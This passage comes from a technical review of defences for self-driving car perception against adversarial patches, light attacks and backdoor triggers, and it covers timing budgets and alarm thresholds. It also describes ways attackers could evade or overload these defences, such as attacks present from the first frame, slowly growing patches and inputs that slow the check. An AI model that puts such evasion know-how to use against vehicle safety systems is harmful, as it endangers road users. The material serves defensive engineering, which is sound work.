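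SafeSign repairs a sign by combining several views of it, taken as the car approaches. Its attention layers learn which views and features to rely on, since glare may spoil only some frames. Combining views helps less if a projector keeps its light on the same digit, because every view then lacks the same information. The repair network could then fill the gap with a plausible but wrong digit.

The researchers tested SafeSign with three recognition models (YOLOv5, LeNet and GoogLeNet) against infrared light, laser beams, shadows and projected images. They report an average accuracy gain of 54.8%, though the paper's introduction describes the same figure as "up to 54.8%". It also matters whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If accuracy was 40% under attack, a 54.8-point gain would bring it to about 95%, while a relative gain of 54.8% would bring it to only 62%. An engineer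 should compare the accuracies themselves, including those on clean signs, before choosing SafeSign.

Collecting several views also takes time. At 50 km/h, the car moves only 46 cm between consecutive frames, so they show nearly the same picture, but it moves 2.8 m in 0.2 seconds. The car could avoid waiting by using frames it has already recorded, but only if its tracker can link the earlier crops to the same sign.

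ViLAS flags attacked signs and doesn't repair them. In *Fast and Lightweight Vision-Language Model for Adversarial Traffic Sign Detection* (2024), Mumcu and Yilmaz describe it as a small vision-language model, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. ViLAS compares the cropped sign with the name of every sign class and turns the scores into probabilities $p_S$. The car's own classifier produces probabilities $p_G$ for the same classes. If the two disagree strongly, the sign is suspicious. The measure of disagreement is

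$$\alpha=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p_S\,\|\,p_G)+D(p_G\,\|\,p_S)\right],\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose there are only two classes, stop sign and speed limit. On a clean stop sign, the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 98% and ViLAS gives it 95%, so $\alpha$ is about 0.01. If an attack makes the classifier give "speed limit" 90% while ViLAS still gives "stop" 95%, $\alpha$ rises to about 2.2. ViLAS raises an alarm when $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold set using clean images.

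Mumcu and Yilmaz tested ViLAS on German traffic signs with four classifiers and four attacks. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. ViLAS averaged 0.94, against 0.75 for a check that compares the classifier's answers before and after removing noise from the image. ViLAS scored 0.91 to 0.99 on attacks that use light and 0.84 to 0.94 on patches.

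These results depend on the two networks making different mistakes. ViLAS uses ResNet-50 to process images. When the classifier was also a ResNet-50, the AUC fell to 0.13 for PGD, an attack that makes small changes to every pixel. Clean images then scored higher than attacked ones 87% of the time, presumably because the attack led both networks to the same wrong answer. Mumcu and Yilmaz therefore recommend choosing an image network as different as possible from the classifier. A carmaker can do that only if its supplier discloses what kind of network it has sold. The second network also needs to recognise signs well, since CLIP, a larger general-purpose vision-language model, had an average AUC of only 0.43.

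ViLAS took 4.4 ms per image on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Even if the car's computer were nine times slower, the check would take about 40 ms and just fit the 43 ms budget. The check can also run in parallel with the classifier, which reduces the added delay further. The 4.4 ms is the total time for 12,630 images divided by the number of images, so a single image could take longer if the software processed them in batches.

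ViLAS needs the classifier's probabilities for every class, and some suppliers may provide only the winning label. Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest that the car could use ViLAS's answer when there is an alarm, which would make a repair unnecessary. Neither ViLAS nor SafeSign can help against a hiding attack, because such an attack leaves no crop to check.

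## Comparing repeated runs or successive frames

ViLAS detects an attack by comparing the output of the car's classifier with that of a second network. Other defences compare several outputs from the car's own network. Some alter the image or the network slightly and run the network again. It usually still recognises a clean stop sign when a small part of the sign is covered, but an output that depends on a patch can change when the patch is covered. Others compare the current frame with earlier ones, because a lorry that was ahead half a second ago should still be there.

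Answers that are too stable can be a sign of an attack, as can disagreement. When a network contains a backdoor, the trigger can dominate the answer so strongly that the rest of the image hardly matters. The answer then stays the same under changes that would alter it for a clean image, and some defences check for this.

### How masking can guarantee the answer

PatchCleanser, the certified defence introduced earlier, owes its guarantee to the way engineers choose the masks. They first decide on the largest patch the classifier has to withstand. They then place the masks so that, wherever such a patch is on the sign, at least one mask covers it completely. If neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart and the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide, the width of each mask has to be

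$$m = p + s - 1$$

With a 64 by 64 pixel sign crop, a patch up to 16 pixels wide and steps of 9 pixels, the masks are 24 pixels wide. Six positions across and six down are enough, so there are 36 masks.

PatchCleanser has the classifier label 36 copies of the crop, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, it accepts that label. If some differ from the majority, it adds a second mask to each of those copies, trying all 36 positions. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, the majority label stands.

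The guarantee holds for any sign that the classifier would label correctly, without a patch, under every pair of these masks. If an attacker puts a patch on such a sign, one mask covers the patch, and that copy gets the correct label and keeps it under any second mask. A copy with a wrong label must still show part of the patch, and its label becomes correct when one of the second masks covers the patch. The second round therefore rejects every wrong minority label and keeps every correct one, however much the attacker knows about the network.

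Engineers can check the condition only on images whose correct label they know. The check takes 666 runs per image, one for each mask and one for each pair of masks. Two 24-pixel masks can hide 28% of the crop, which helps explain why so few German traffic signs passed with a normally trained classifier.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed patch size. If the patch is 17 pixels wide instead of 16, no single mask covers it in some positions. Larger masks would fix that but hide more of the sign. Masks built for one patch may also fail against two. The two paper bars that misled four classifiers in the test described earlier together covered about 19% of the sign, and a mask would have to span both. A laser beam across the whole sign is too long for any of the masks, and PatchCleanser also did badly against infrared marks.

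### Damaging or covering the image to find a trigger

A carmaker that buys its network from a supplier can't inspect the training data, so it may want to check each image for backdoor triggers while the car is driving. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, proposes TeCo, a check that needs only the network's final label. TeCo damages the image in 15 ordinary ways, such as adding noise or blur, and raises the severity of each through up to five levels until the label changes. It records the level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does.

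The predicted label of a clean image tends to change at about the same severity whatever the kind of damage. A trigger may withstand some kinds of damage and fail quickly under others, so the severity at which the label changes varies more. TeCo raises an alarm if the standard deviation of these severity levels exceeds a threshold. With only four kinds of damage, a clean sign might give levels of 3, 3, 4 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a sign with a trigger might give 1, 6, 6 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

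*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed for vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other software to use. Many developers download these encoders ready-made and don't know how they were trained. BackdoorIDS divides the image into 256 tiles, covers them one after another in random order, and runs the encoder at each step. It stops after three quarters of the sequence because by then even a clean image has lost so much that its embedding changes abruptly.

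While the trigger is visible, covering other parts of the image hardly changes the embedding. Once the mask hides enough of the trigger, the encoder responds to the rest of the picture and the embedding changes abruptly. A clean image's embedding changes gradually. The software measures how far apart the first five embeddings are, multiplies that distance by a fixed factor, and uses the result as the radius for grouping the whole sequence. It raises an alarm if there is more than one group.

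On German traffic signs with a white square as the trigger, BackdoorIDS detected 82.8% of the attacked images and flagged 19.2% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues found that the trigger had worked on only about half of the missed images, so the miss rate overstates the danger. The false alarms are more serious, because a car that records 22 frames on its way to a stop sign would get about four on average. When the researchers counted every flagged image as a failure, accuracy on clean signs fell from 75% to a reported 56%, although their counts of the images that passed imply about 64%.

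A coarser grid of 64 tiles produces fewer false alarms. With a large encoder called CLIP, it cut the false-alarm rate from 25.8% to 6.7%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 95.8% to 86.4%. Compression can also matter if the car's image processor uses it. With CLIP, BackdoorIDS stopped working on images saved as JPEGs at a quality setting below 40.

### Amplified copies and stored examples

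IBD-PSC alters the network and leaves the image alone. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, use the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network by learned factors. They multiply these factors by 1.5, starting with the last layer and working backwards until the altered copy gets more than 60% of a small set of clean images wrong. They then make four more copies, each with one more amplified layer. If the original network gives an image the label $y$, and copy $i$ gives that label a probability of $F_i(x)_y$, the score is

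$$\mathrm{PSC}(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}F_i(x)_y$$

For clean images, the copies' confidence in the original label drops, so the score is low. For images with a trigger, the confidence usually stays close to 1. IBD-PSC flags an image when its score is above 0.9.

On German traffic signs, IBD-PSC had an average AUC of 0.97 over seven backdoor attacks, against 0.91 for TeCo in the same tests. Hou and colleagues also measured false alarms on networks without a backdoor, as most carmakers would have. The false alarm rate was 6.1% to 7.0% on traffic signs, the worst of the three datasets, but only 0.3% to 0.4% on a 200-class set of everyday photographs. A threshold that gives few false alarms on everyday photographs could therefore still give too many in a car.

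In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell at almost the same rate for images with and without the trigger pattern. That suggests IBD-PSC would be of little use against a laser beam or an ordinary adversarial patch, which don't rely on tampered training data. IBD-PSC also can't recover the correct label, so it can only flag the image as suspect.

Some triggers work only on certain objects. A sticker might make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign but have no effect on any other sign. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on traffic signs in which IBD-PSC had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.53 on two such attacks, about the same as guessing. IBD-PSC averaged 0.84 over nine attacks. The paper's own method, also called TED++, averaged 0.96 and never fell below 0.91.

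TED++ compares an image with stored clean images at each layer of the network. If the network labels a sign "stop", the stored images nearest to it should include stop signs at every layer. A speed limit sign with a trigger may be nearest to other speed limit signs in the early layers and get closer to stop signs only in later ones. At each layer, TED++ ranks the stored images by distance and records the rank of the nearest one with the predicted label. If that image is further away than clean images normally are from each other, TED++ assigns the worst possible rank. It flags the image being tested if the ranks across all layers don't fit the pattern that the stored images produce.

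Le and colleagues gave TED++ five clean images of each class, or 215 for the 43 German sign classes. With two per class, the average AUC on traffic signs was still 0.88. It was 0.87 when 40% of the classes had no stored images and the rest had five each. A carmaker could collect that many photographs in a day, but it would also need access to the values inside the network's layers.

### Counting the runs

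Every extra run of the network takes time. If the runs follow one another, $N$ runs of a network that takes $T$ milliseconds add

$$\Delta t = (N-1)\,T$$

because the car would have needed one run anyway. In tests by Hou and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-18, a small classifier, took 5 ms per image. The table applies that figure to each defence and also shows how fast the classifier would have to be to stay within the 43 ms that the car approaching the stop sign can spare.

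| Defence | Runs per sign | Added delay at 5 ms per run | Longest run that fits 43 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks that agree | 36 | 175 ms | 1.2 ms |
| TeCo | 16 to 76 | 75 to 375 ms | 2.9 to 0.6 ms |
| BackdoorIDS, 256 tiles | about 192 | about 955 ms | 0.2 ms |
| BackdoorIDS, 64 tiles | about 48 | about 235 ms | 0.9 ms |
| IBD-PSC | 6 | 25 ms | 8.6 ms |
| TED++ | 1, plus the comparisons | Time for the comparisons | Depends on the comparisons |

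TeCo's delay depends on the image. It needs only 16 runs if the mildest damage changes the label every time, but it can need all 76 if the label is robust. PatchCleanser takes another 36 runs for every masked copy that disagrees with the majority, so it is slowest when there may be an attack. Using nine masks instead of 36 would cut its added delay on a clean crop to 40 ms, but each mask would have to be 32 pixels wide and would hide a quarter of the sign.

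The defences that need the fewest runs also need the most access to the network, so a carmaker that has only a compiled version may have to use the slower ones.

A graphics processor can shorten the delay by working on many copies at once. On an RTX 4090 desktop card, BackdoorIDS took 32 ms per traffic sign, far less than the 955 ms in the table. That would fit the budget with 11 ms to spare, but a car's computer half as fast would exceed it. With CLIP, a much larger network, the check took over 200 ms on the same card. IBD-PSC took 17 ms in total, 12 ms more than the undefended network, but Hou and colleagues ran the amplified copies on separate machines. A car would need several processors, or enough spare capacity on one, to do the same. Le and colleagues report that TED++ takes about as long as earlier methods on small images, but warn that its comparisons can require a lot of computation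 in very deep networks.

The table also assumes one sign in view, and two signs at a junction double the work. On a full-frame object detector that takes 40 ms, IBD-PSC would add 200 ms and 36 masks would add 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 m. All five defences were built for networks that label or encode an image, and none of them recovers an object that a detector has missed.

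*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that certified defences are impractical for cars because the computation they need grows exponentially with the size of the input. That isn't true of PatchCleanser, whose number of masks depends on how large the patch is relative to the image. A higher-resolution image makes each run slower but doesn't add runs. The paper's conclusion still holds for the stop sign, where 36 runs in a row are too many.

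### Comparing a frame with one from half a second earlier

A defence that compares frames can reuse detector outputs the car has already computed. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a defence against hiding attacks that compares the object detector's output for the current frame with its output from half a second earlier. The detector in the tests, YOLOv5s, produces 25,200 candidate boxes per frame and later discards most of them. ADAV calculates the mean squared difference between the two frames' candidate boxes. This difference averaged 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 when the later frame contained a patch, because the patch suppresses many boxes at once.

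If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV looks for the pixels responsible. It calculates the gradient of the difference with respect to the image, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the change in output. It then adds up the gradients in overlapping blocks of 20 by 20 pixels and covers every block whose total is above

$$n = \tilde{x} + \lambda Q$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the median of the totals, $Q$ is the spread between their lower and upper quartiles, and $\lambda$ is a constant that Mu tuned. The detector processes the repaired frame again. Its output goes into a queue that supplies the comparison for frames half a second later.

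Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos from BDD100K, a public set of driving recordings, and on copies with a digitally added patch that drifted across the picture and changed size. The table gives the mean AP and the time per frame on a T4, a data-centre graphics card. Gradient smoothing weakens areas with a lot of fine detail.

| Defence | AP under attack | AP on clean video | Time per attacked frame |
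|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 46 | 16 ms |
| Gradient smoothing | 30 | 38 | 29 ms |
| JPEG compression | 23 | 41 | 125 ms |
| Universal Defensive Frame | 20 | 43 | 16 ms |
| ADAV | 36 | 44 | 50 ms |

ADAV recovered 14 of the 24 points lost to the patch but scored 2 points lower on clean video. The Universal Defensive Frame, the learned border described earlier, did slightly worse under attack than no defence. The evidence for ADAV comes from one author's tests of one detector with pasted patches, so it is much more limited than the benchmark evidence for NutNet and NAPGuard.

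On clean video a frame took 18 ms, so the comparison adds about 2 ms. On attacked video the added delay is 34 ms, which is within the 43 ms budget for a single frame. But at 50 ms per frame, one processor can't handle frames as fast as the camera produces them. The tracker needs the fifth frame to confirm the sign, and by then the result would be about 100 ms late. ADAV would need a second or faster processor.

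For large patches, ADAV flagged 95% of the attacked frames, 83% of its alarms were correct, and it classified 88% of all frames correctly. By these figures, it also flagged about 19% of the clean frames. Mu considers that acceptable because the search for suspicious blocks may then find nothing to cover, but the search still takes time. If a fifth of clean frames took 50 ms instead of 18 ms, clean video would run at about 41 frames a second, below the 56 that Mu measured. An engineer should measure false alarms and speed on the same recordings.

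### Comparing the car's motion with a forecast

Some defences follow a detected object from frame to frame and check whether it moves as that kind of object should. Han and colleagues list PercepGuard as an example and note that such checks fail against hiding attacks, which leave no detected object to follow. VisionGuard avoids this problem by monitoring the car it protects.

VisionGuard relies on the fact that a physical attack, such as a patch or sticker, rarely works at every distance and angle. As the car approaches a sign, the detector may miss it, find it and miss it again. The car then brakes, releases the brakes and brakes again. VisionGuard takes the car's motion from GPS and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and removes measurement noise. It then forecasts the next readings from recent ones, using a standard statistical method for time series.

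Suppose a car is braking for a stop sign and its speed readings fall from 10.0 to 9.7 to 9.4 m/s. The forecast for the next reading is 9.1 m/s. If the detector loses the sign and the brakes release, the reading stays at 9.4 m/s, which is 0.3 m/s above the forecast. The road surface could cause one such difference, so VisionGuard issues a warning and keeps monitoring the speed. It reports an attack if the differences add up to more than a threshold, and otherwise withdraws the warning.

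Han and colleagues tested VisionGuard against nine attacks, in two driving simulators and with physical objects, varying distance, angle and weather. The attacks made networks misread objects, miss them or report ones that weren't there, and some targeted systems that combine cameras with LiDAR. The researchers report that VisionGuard had a higher detection rate and a shorter response time than a certified defence and another consistency check. It handles a few numbers instead of images, so it needs no extra network runs and its computing time should hardly affect the delay budget.

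The time before the alarm matters more, because VisionGuard can detect an attack only after the car has reacted to it by changing its motion. That may be soon enough to stop a car from braking for a false obstacle, but it is less helpful in the 0.7 seconds available at the stop sign.

### Attacks from the first frame and sudden changes

ADAV assumes that the first half second of video is clean. The patch never appeared in the first second of Mu's test videos, so the assumption always held. If a parked car started up facing a patch, or a camera restarted in front of one, ADAV would store an attacked output as its reference. The next frames would match it, so ADAV would raise no alarm. Mu suggests cleaning those first frames with another method, such as gradient smoothing, but gradient smoothing recovered only a third of the lost AP in the same tests.

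A patch that grows slowly in the image may cause a similar problem. ADAV flagged only 52% of frames with smaller patches, and it stores the output of every unflagged frame as clean. A patch 20 m away looks about 50% wider after half a second at 50 km/h but only 7% wider at 10 km/h, so at low speed the current and stored outputs may never differ enough to raise an alarm. ADAV still flagged large patches reliably in the tests, where the patch also grew and shrank, but a slow approach to a patched sign would be worth testing separately.

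VisionGuard has a comparable gap when an attack works in every frame. If the detector never finds the stop sign, the car continues at a steady 50 km/h, as forecast. Han and colleagues argue that existing attacks can't work this consistently, and the roadside tests described earlier support that claim, since the printed attacks worked poorly close up. But some production cars store a sign after a single detection. If an attacker plants a false stop sign, such a car might brake smoothly for it, just as it would for a real one. Han and colleagues also assume that the attacker's object doesn't move and that the GPS and inertial readings are genuine, and they leave out attacks with projectors and screens.

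Sudden changes in an ordinary scene cause the opposite error. When a car turns at 30 degrees a second, the picture from a camera with a 60-degree field of view shifts by a quarter of its width in half a second, and most boxes move or vanish. A tunnel exit or a lorry pulling in ahead can also change the detector's output sharply. An emergency stop departs sharply from VisionGuard's forecast, whether an attack or a child running into the road caused it.

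ADAV's repair step could hide a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, because it covers the pixels that contributed most to the change in output. The small loss of AP on clean video suggests that this seldom happens in ordinary driving, but an average over thousands of frames can still include a few dangerous ones. Engineers can check by replaying recordings of people and vehicles that appear suddenly and looking at what the defence covers.

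## Measuring the added delay on the vehicle's computer

Replaying recordings also shows how much delay a defence adds in a particular car. Engineers can rarely get this figure from a paper, because published times often come from desktop or server graphics cards processing small images with nothing else running. In a car, the defence may have to share a smaller processor with several networks.

### Why published times are too low

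The choice of processor can change the delay several times over. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) presents an industry benchmark for comparing in-car computers. One of its tests runs SSD, a one-stage object detector, on an image of 3840 by 2160 pixels. On a V100, a server graphics card, one frame in a thousand took longer than 592 ms (the 99.9th percentile). On the newer H100, the 99.9th percentile was 103 to 107 ms. Chips for cars range from five to a thousand trillion operations a second, so a claim that a defence runs in real time means little without the name of the processor.

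Small test images also lower the published times. The SSD test image used by Shojaei and colleagues has 48 times as many pixels as the 416 by 416 images on which Zheng and colleagues timed patch defences. Shojaei and colleagues chose this size because carmakers can already buy cameras with that resolution, which helps in detecting small or distant objects.

Published averages are also too low. On the H100, SSD took 76 to 78 ms on average, nearly 30 ms less than its 99.9th percentile. That difference is about two thirds of the 43 ms that the car approaching the stop sign can spare.

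Many published times also cover only the network's own computation. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured a full-size driverless vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Getting from perception to a decision took 522 ms on average, including 369 ms for passing messages between programs. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Oops! It's Too Late. Your Autonomous Driving System Needs a Faster Middleware*, traced most of such delay to copying data and converting it between formats, which takes longer for large messages such as camera images. A defence that runs as a separate program has to receive every frame this way. If it repairs the image, it also has to send back the whole frame, which is about 6 MB for an uncompressed 1920 by 1080 colour image, while a defence that only flags frames sends a single value.

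The computing time is therefore a lower bound on the delay. As *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* points out, it can rule out a defence but can't show that one is fast enough. A defence with a published time of 60 ms on a processor faster than the car's is too slow for the 43 ms budget, but one with a published time of 20 ms still needs a test in the car.

### A measuring procedure

Engineers can measure the added delay in six steps:

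1. Install the defence on the car's own computer, with the power settings it will have on the road, and let the computer warm up.
2. Feed in images at full size and at the normal frame rate from every camera.
3. Run all the other software that shares the processor, including the perception networks, the localisation software and any dashboard applications.
4. Record when the camera captured each frame and when the planner could first use the result.
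5. Play the same recordings with the defence switched off and on, and repeat each run several times.
6. Report the mean, the 99th percentile, the maximum, the share of frames over the delay budget and the number of frames that never produced a result.

The normal frame rate in step 2 matters because a queue can't build up if the computer receives each image only after finishing the last one. Shojaei and colleagues run tests that send images as fast as the computer can process them and tests that send them at a fixed rate, which is closer to how a camera works.

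Step 3 includes dashboard software because some cars run it on the same chip as the driving software. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) tests this combination and reports the share of runs that miss the deadline and the 99th-percentile delay. It argues that a stable delay within the limit matters more than the lowest possible delay.

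Step 4 requires the clocks to agree. The model car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) has separate clocks in the camera, the chassis and the computer, so its developers had to compare timestamps across all three. Its median delay from capture to motor command was 59.5 ms, of which the network took 2.5 ms. The images travel over a wireless link, so the network's share of the delay will differ in a real car. The capture timestamp leaves out the sensor's exposure and readout time, and He and Shi likewise started timing only when the software was about to send the frame. Engineers can check for the missing time by filming a flashing lamp whose switching times they know. This check needs the live camera because recordings also leave out exposure and readout time.

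With the same recording in both runs, engineers can calculate the added delay frame by frame. If frame $i$ takes $t_i^{\text{off}}$ from capture to result without the defence and $t_i^{\text{on}}$ with it, the added delay is

$$\Delta t_i = t_i^{\text{on}} - t_i^{\text{off}}$$

Adding percentiles from separate tests can give the wrong total delay. If the network's 99th percentile is 50 ms and the defence's is 70 ms, the 99th percentile of the two in series could be well below 120 ms, because the two may not be slow on the same frames. It could also exceed 120 ms if they compete for the same processor.

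The test also has to run long enough to capture rare delays. He and Shi recorded five runs of 1,000 frames for each setting and discarded the first 100 frames. At 30 frames a second, that is under three minutes of driving. It yields about 50 frames above the 99th percentile and probably none above the 99.99th, the level that Lin and colleagues wanted systems to meet. MLPerf Automotive uses the 99.9th percentile because a stricter one would lengthen the test from about a day to weeks.

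Frames without a result need a separate count because they are left out of any average delay. Otherwise, a defence that abandons every difficult frame would look fast.

### Several networks on one processor

A defence that uses its own network competes with the car's other networks for computing time. In *Prophet*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran three networks on one graphics processor: an object detector, a lane detector and one that labels every pixel. Each usually took less than 200 ms per frame, but the car's software combines their results, and the gap between one combined result and the next was usually over 250 ms and sometimes over 800 ms. The gaps were longer because the software could only combine results for frames that all three networks had processed, and each network picked up new frames at its own pace. One might finish frame 2 while another had skipped to frame 3.

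The networks' running times varied as well. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object and then examine each one, so a crowded street takes longer to process than an empty road. For the two-stage detector and two lane-finding networks, the number of proposals had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the time spent on the later steps. One-stage detectors examine a fixed number of candidates, and their running times vary less.

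The software in *Prophet* predicts how long each network will take, stops a run that is about to miss its deadline, and makes the faster networks wait for the slower ones. With this software, the gap between combined results stayed within 150 ms, and the share of missing combined results fell from 5.4% to under 1%.

Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe PP-DNN in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*. It reduces computation by running the networks only on critical frames, and only on the regions around tracked objects in those frames. A frame is critical if it differs enough from the previous one, if a small tracker has lost objects, if the traffic scene requires it, or if too much time has passed since the last critical frame. PP-DNN predicts the results for the frames in between.

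The researchers tested PP-DNN with three networks on one server graphics card, using 2,629 driving images at 30 frames a second. It raised the share of frames that led to a combined result from 8.6% to 62.5%, although the object detector processed only 459 frames and predictions filled many of the gaps. The share of objects found, compared with running the detector on every frame, rose from 15% to 42%. Skipping outdated frames, one part of the system, raised that share to 56% on its own, so a carmaker may get much of the benefit from this simple rule.

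The delays are harder to interpret because two of the figures conflict. The paper reports that PP-DNN cut the average time from capture to combined result from 1,989 ms to 349 ms, but it also gives 815 ms as the 99th percentile without PP-DNN. With that percentile and a longest delay of 2,072 ms, the average without PP-DNN could be at most about 830 ms. Even 349 ms is above the paper's example deadline of 200 ms and far above the 100 ms requirement.

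An engineer could apply the same idea to a defence and check only critical frames, but an attack on a sign might not make a frame critical. PP-DNN shrinks frames to 25 by 25 pixels before comparing them. A sign 40 pixels wide in a 1920 by 1080 frame then fills about half of one pixel, so a laser that suddenly lights it would hardly change the comparison. The regions around tracked objects don't help with a hiding attack either.

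Smaller regions may also save less time than expected because Faster R-CNN enlarges small images before processing them, usually until the shorter side is 800 pixels. By the formula in the PP-DNN paper, a 100 by 100 pixel crop needs about 60% of the computation of a 1280 by 720 frame, although it has only about 1% of the pixels. Engineers should time a defence on crops of the sizes it will receive.

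### How a few milliseconds can stop a car

Small delays matter most when a system is already close to its time limit. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) studied Autoware and Apollo, another open-source driving system. On a desktop graphics card, LiDAR obstacle detection took 116 ms on average in Apollo and 128 ms in Autoware, both longer than the 100 ms between scans at ten scans a second. Apollo's camera detection took 8 ms. In Apollo, each additional detected object added about 0.8 ms. When processing a scan takes too long, Apollo skips to the newest scan and drops those in between.

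The researchers then altered recorded LiDAR scans to make detection slower, for example by adding copies of vehicles already in the scene. This raised the average delay of CenterPoint, the detector used in Autoware, by 11.5 ms. They also report a 9% rise in the share of dropped frames. This is best read as nine percentage points, because the share of frames that took over 100 ms in their simulation rose from 13.8% to 23%, a relative increase of two thirds.

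In the simulation, the car had to drive 60 m and change lanes, which took 30 seconds in the original scene. After the researchers added four vehicles in the next lane, the car stopped and never completed the manoeuvre. They traced this to the dropped frames. When the tracker received no detections of a vehicle for over a second, it deleted that vehicle and treated the next detection as a new one with no history. This made the predicted paths poor, and the car kept recalculating its route until it froze.

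The four vehicles may also have made the lane change harder, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The researchers argue that the lane change was still safe and that detection accuracy stayed the same. In a separate test on recorded scenes, dropped frames shifted the end point of predicted paths by at most 34 cm on average, because no more than two frames in a row were missing. This suggests that long gaps do far more harm than short, scattered ones, so engineers should also record the longest run of frames without a result.

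An 11.5 ms delay is shorter than that of any patch defence in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. But even a fast defence could cause dropped frames if it runs in series on the same processor as a perception network that already uses most of its frame interval.

### The slow frames in an hour of driving

Suppose a check takes 25 ms on average, which fits the 43 ms budget, but has a 99th percentile of 70 ms. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so the check would take longer than 70 ms on about 1,080 of them, or one every 3.3 seconds. If the slow frames occur at random, about one in five 22-frame approaches to a stop sign would include at least one.

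A slow frame can also delay the frames after it. If one processor checks every frame in order and one check takes 70 ms, the next three results arrive 62, 53 and 45 ms after capture, even if their own checks take only 25 ms. One slow check puts four frames over the budget. If the processor skips to the newest frame instead, it loses one frame, and the next result arrives 28 ms after capture. Skipping works well for a stop sign that stays in view, but an attack that lasts a single frame could be in the skipped frame.

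### Inputs that slow the check, and a time limit

Some defences, such as PatchCleanser and ADAV, take longer on images that look attacked. An attacker who can change what the camera sees may therefore be able to slow the defence. Pham and colleagues cite several studies in which specially prepared inputs slow camera and LiDAR detectors by giving them more candidate objects to sort through. Those studies targeted detectors, but the same weakness could affect any defence that does more work on suspicious images.

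A defence that does the same calculation on every frame is harder to slow down. In tests by Shojaei and colleagues, SSD's average processing time was nearly the same on real and synthetic road scenes because that time depended on the image size. Engineers can make other defences more predictable by capping the number of regions or repeated runs per frame.

They also need a time limit, such as 43 ms at the stop sign, and a rule for what happens when the check exceeds it. If the car treats an unfinished check as clean, an attacker can switch off the defence by slowing it down. If the car treats it as an alarm, an attacker or a busy street can cause false alarms. With the 25 ms check above, at least 1,080 frames an hour would trigger the rule. The car could instead keep the last finished result for a few frames and raise an alarm only if the delay continues. This tolerates isolated slow frames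 but gives an attacker a short unchecked period.

Reaching the time limit should also free the processor. Liu, Dong and colleagues note that software can't interrupt a calculation already running on a graphics processor, so discarding a late result doesn't help the next frame. Engineers can divide the check into short stages and measure the elapsed time after each one, so that an overdue check stops at the end of its current stage. They can test the limit by adding artificial delays of up to several seconds to the check and confirming that the car applies the default every time.

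## Setting the alarm threshold and the car's response

A check that finishes within its time limit produces a score, and the car treats the frame as attacked if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to each one, so engineers have to choose the threshold and the response together.

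### Why most alarms are false

At a false alarm rate of 1%, a defence that checks all 108,000 frames a camera records in an hour raises 1,080 false alarms.

To work out the chance that an alarm is real, engineers have to assume how often attacks happen. If $q$ is the share of frames that show an attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the chance is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{dq}{dq+f(1-q)}$$

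Suppose a car passes one attacked sign in 1,000 hours of driving, and the sign is in view for 22 frames. The camera records 108 million frames in that time, so $q$ is about 2 in 10 million. With a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the defence raises 16 or 17 true alarms and about 1.08 million false ones, so about one alarm in 65,000 is real.

Catching every attack would increase the share of alarms that are real to one in 49,000, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would increase it to one in 6,500. For half of the alarms to be real, the defence could raise only one false alarm about every 61 hours.

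A defence that checks only cropped signs raises fewer false alarms because it runs fewer checks. If the car passes 30 signs an hour, the defence checks 660 crops and raises about seven false alarms in that hour at the same 1% rate. One alarm in 400 would then be real.

### Choosing the threshold from clean drives

Engineers can set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate without attacked images or any guess about which attacks the car will meet. They drive the car on ordinary roads and run the check on every frame, storing the scores without letting them affect the car. At 30 frames per second, 100 hours of driving produces 10.8 million scores. If the engineers accept five false alarms in that time, they rank the scores and put the threshold between the fifth and sixth highest. They then run the check on attacked images to measure the detection rate at that threshold.

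Researchers usually choose a threshold using a mixed set of clean and attacked images. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues did this in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) for a detector that compares a classifier's output for a sign with its output for a copy at a different brightness. For one classifier they chose a threshold of 0.43, which caught 80% of the attacked images and flagged 19% of the clean ones. At that rate, the detector would flag about four frames on every approach to a clean sign. A second classifier needed a threshold of 0.78, which caught 95% of the attacked images and flagged 4% of the clean ones. Engineers therefore have to reset the threshold whenever the supplier updates the network.

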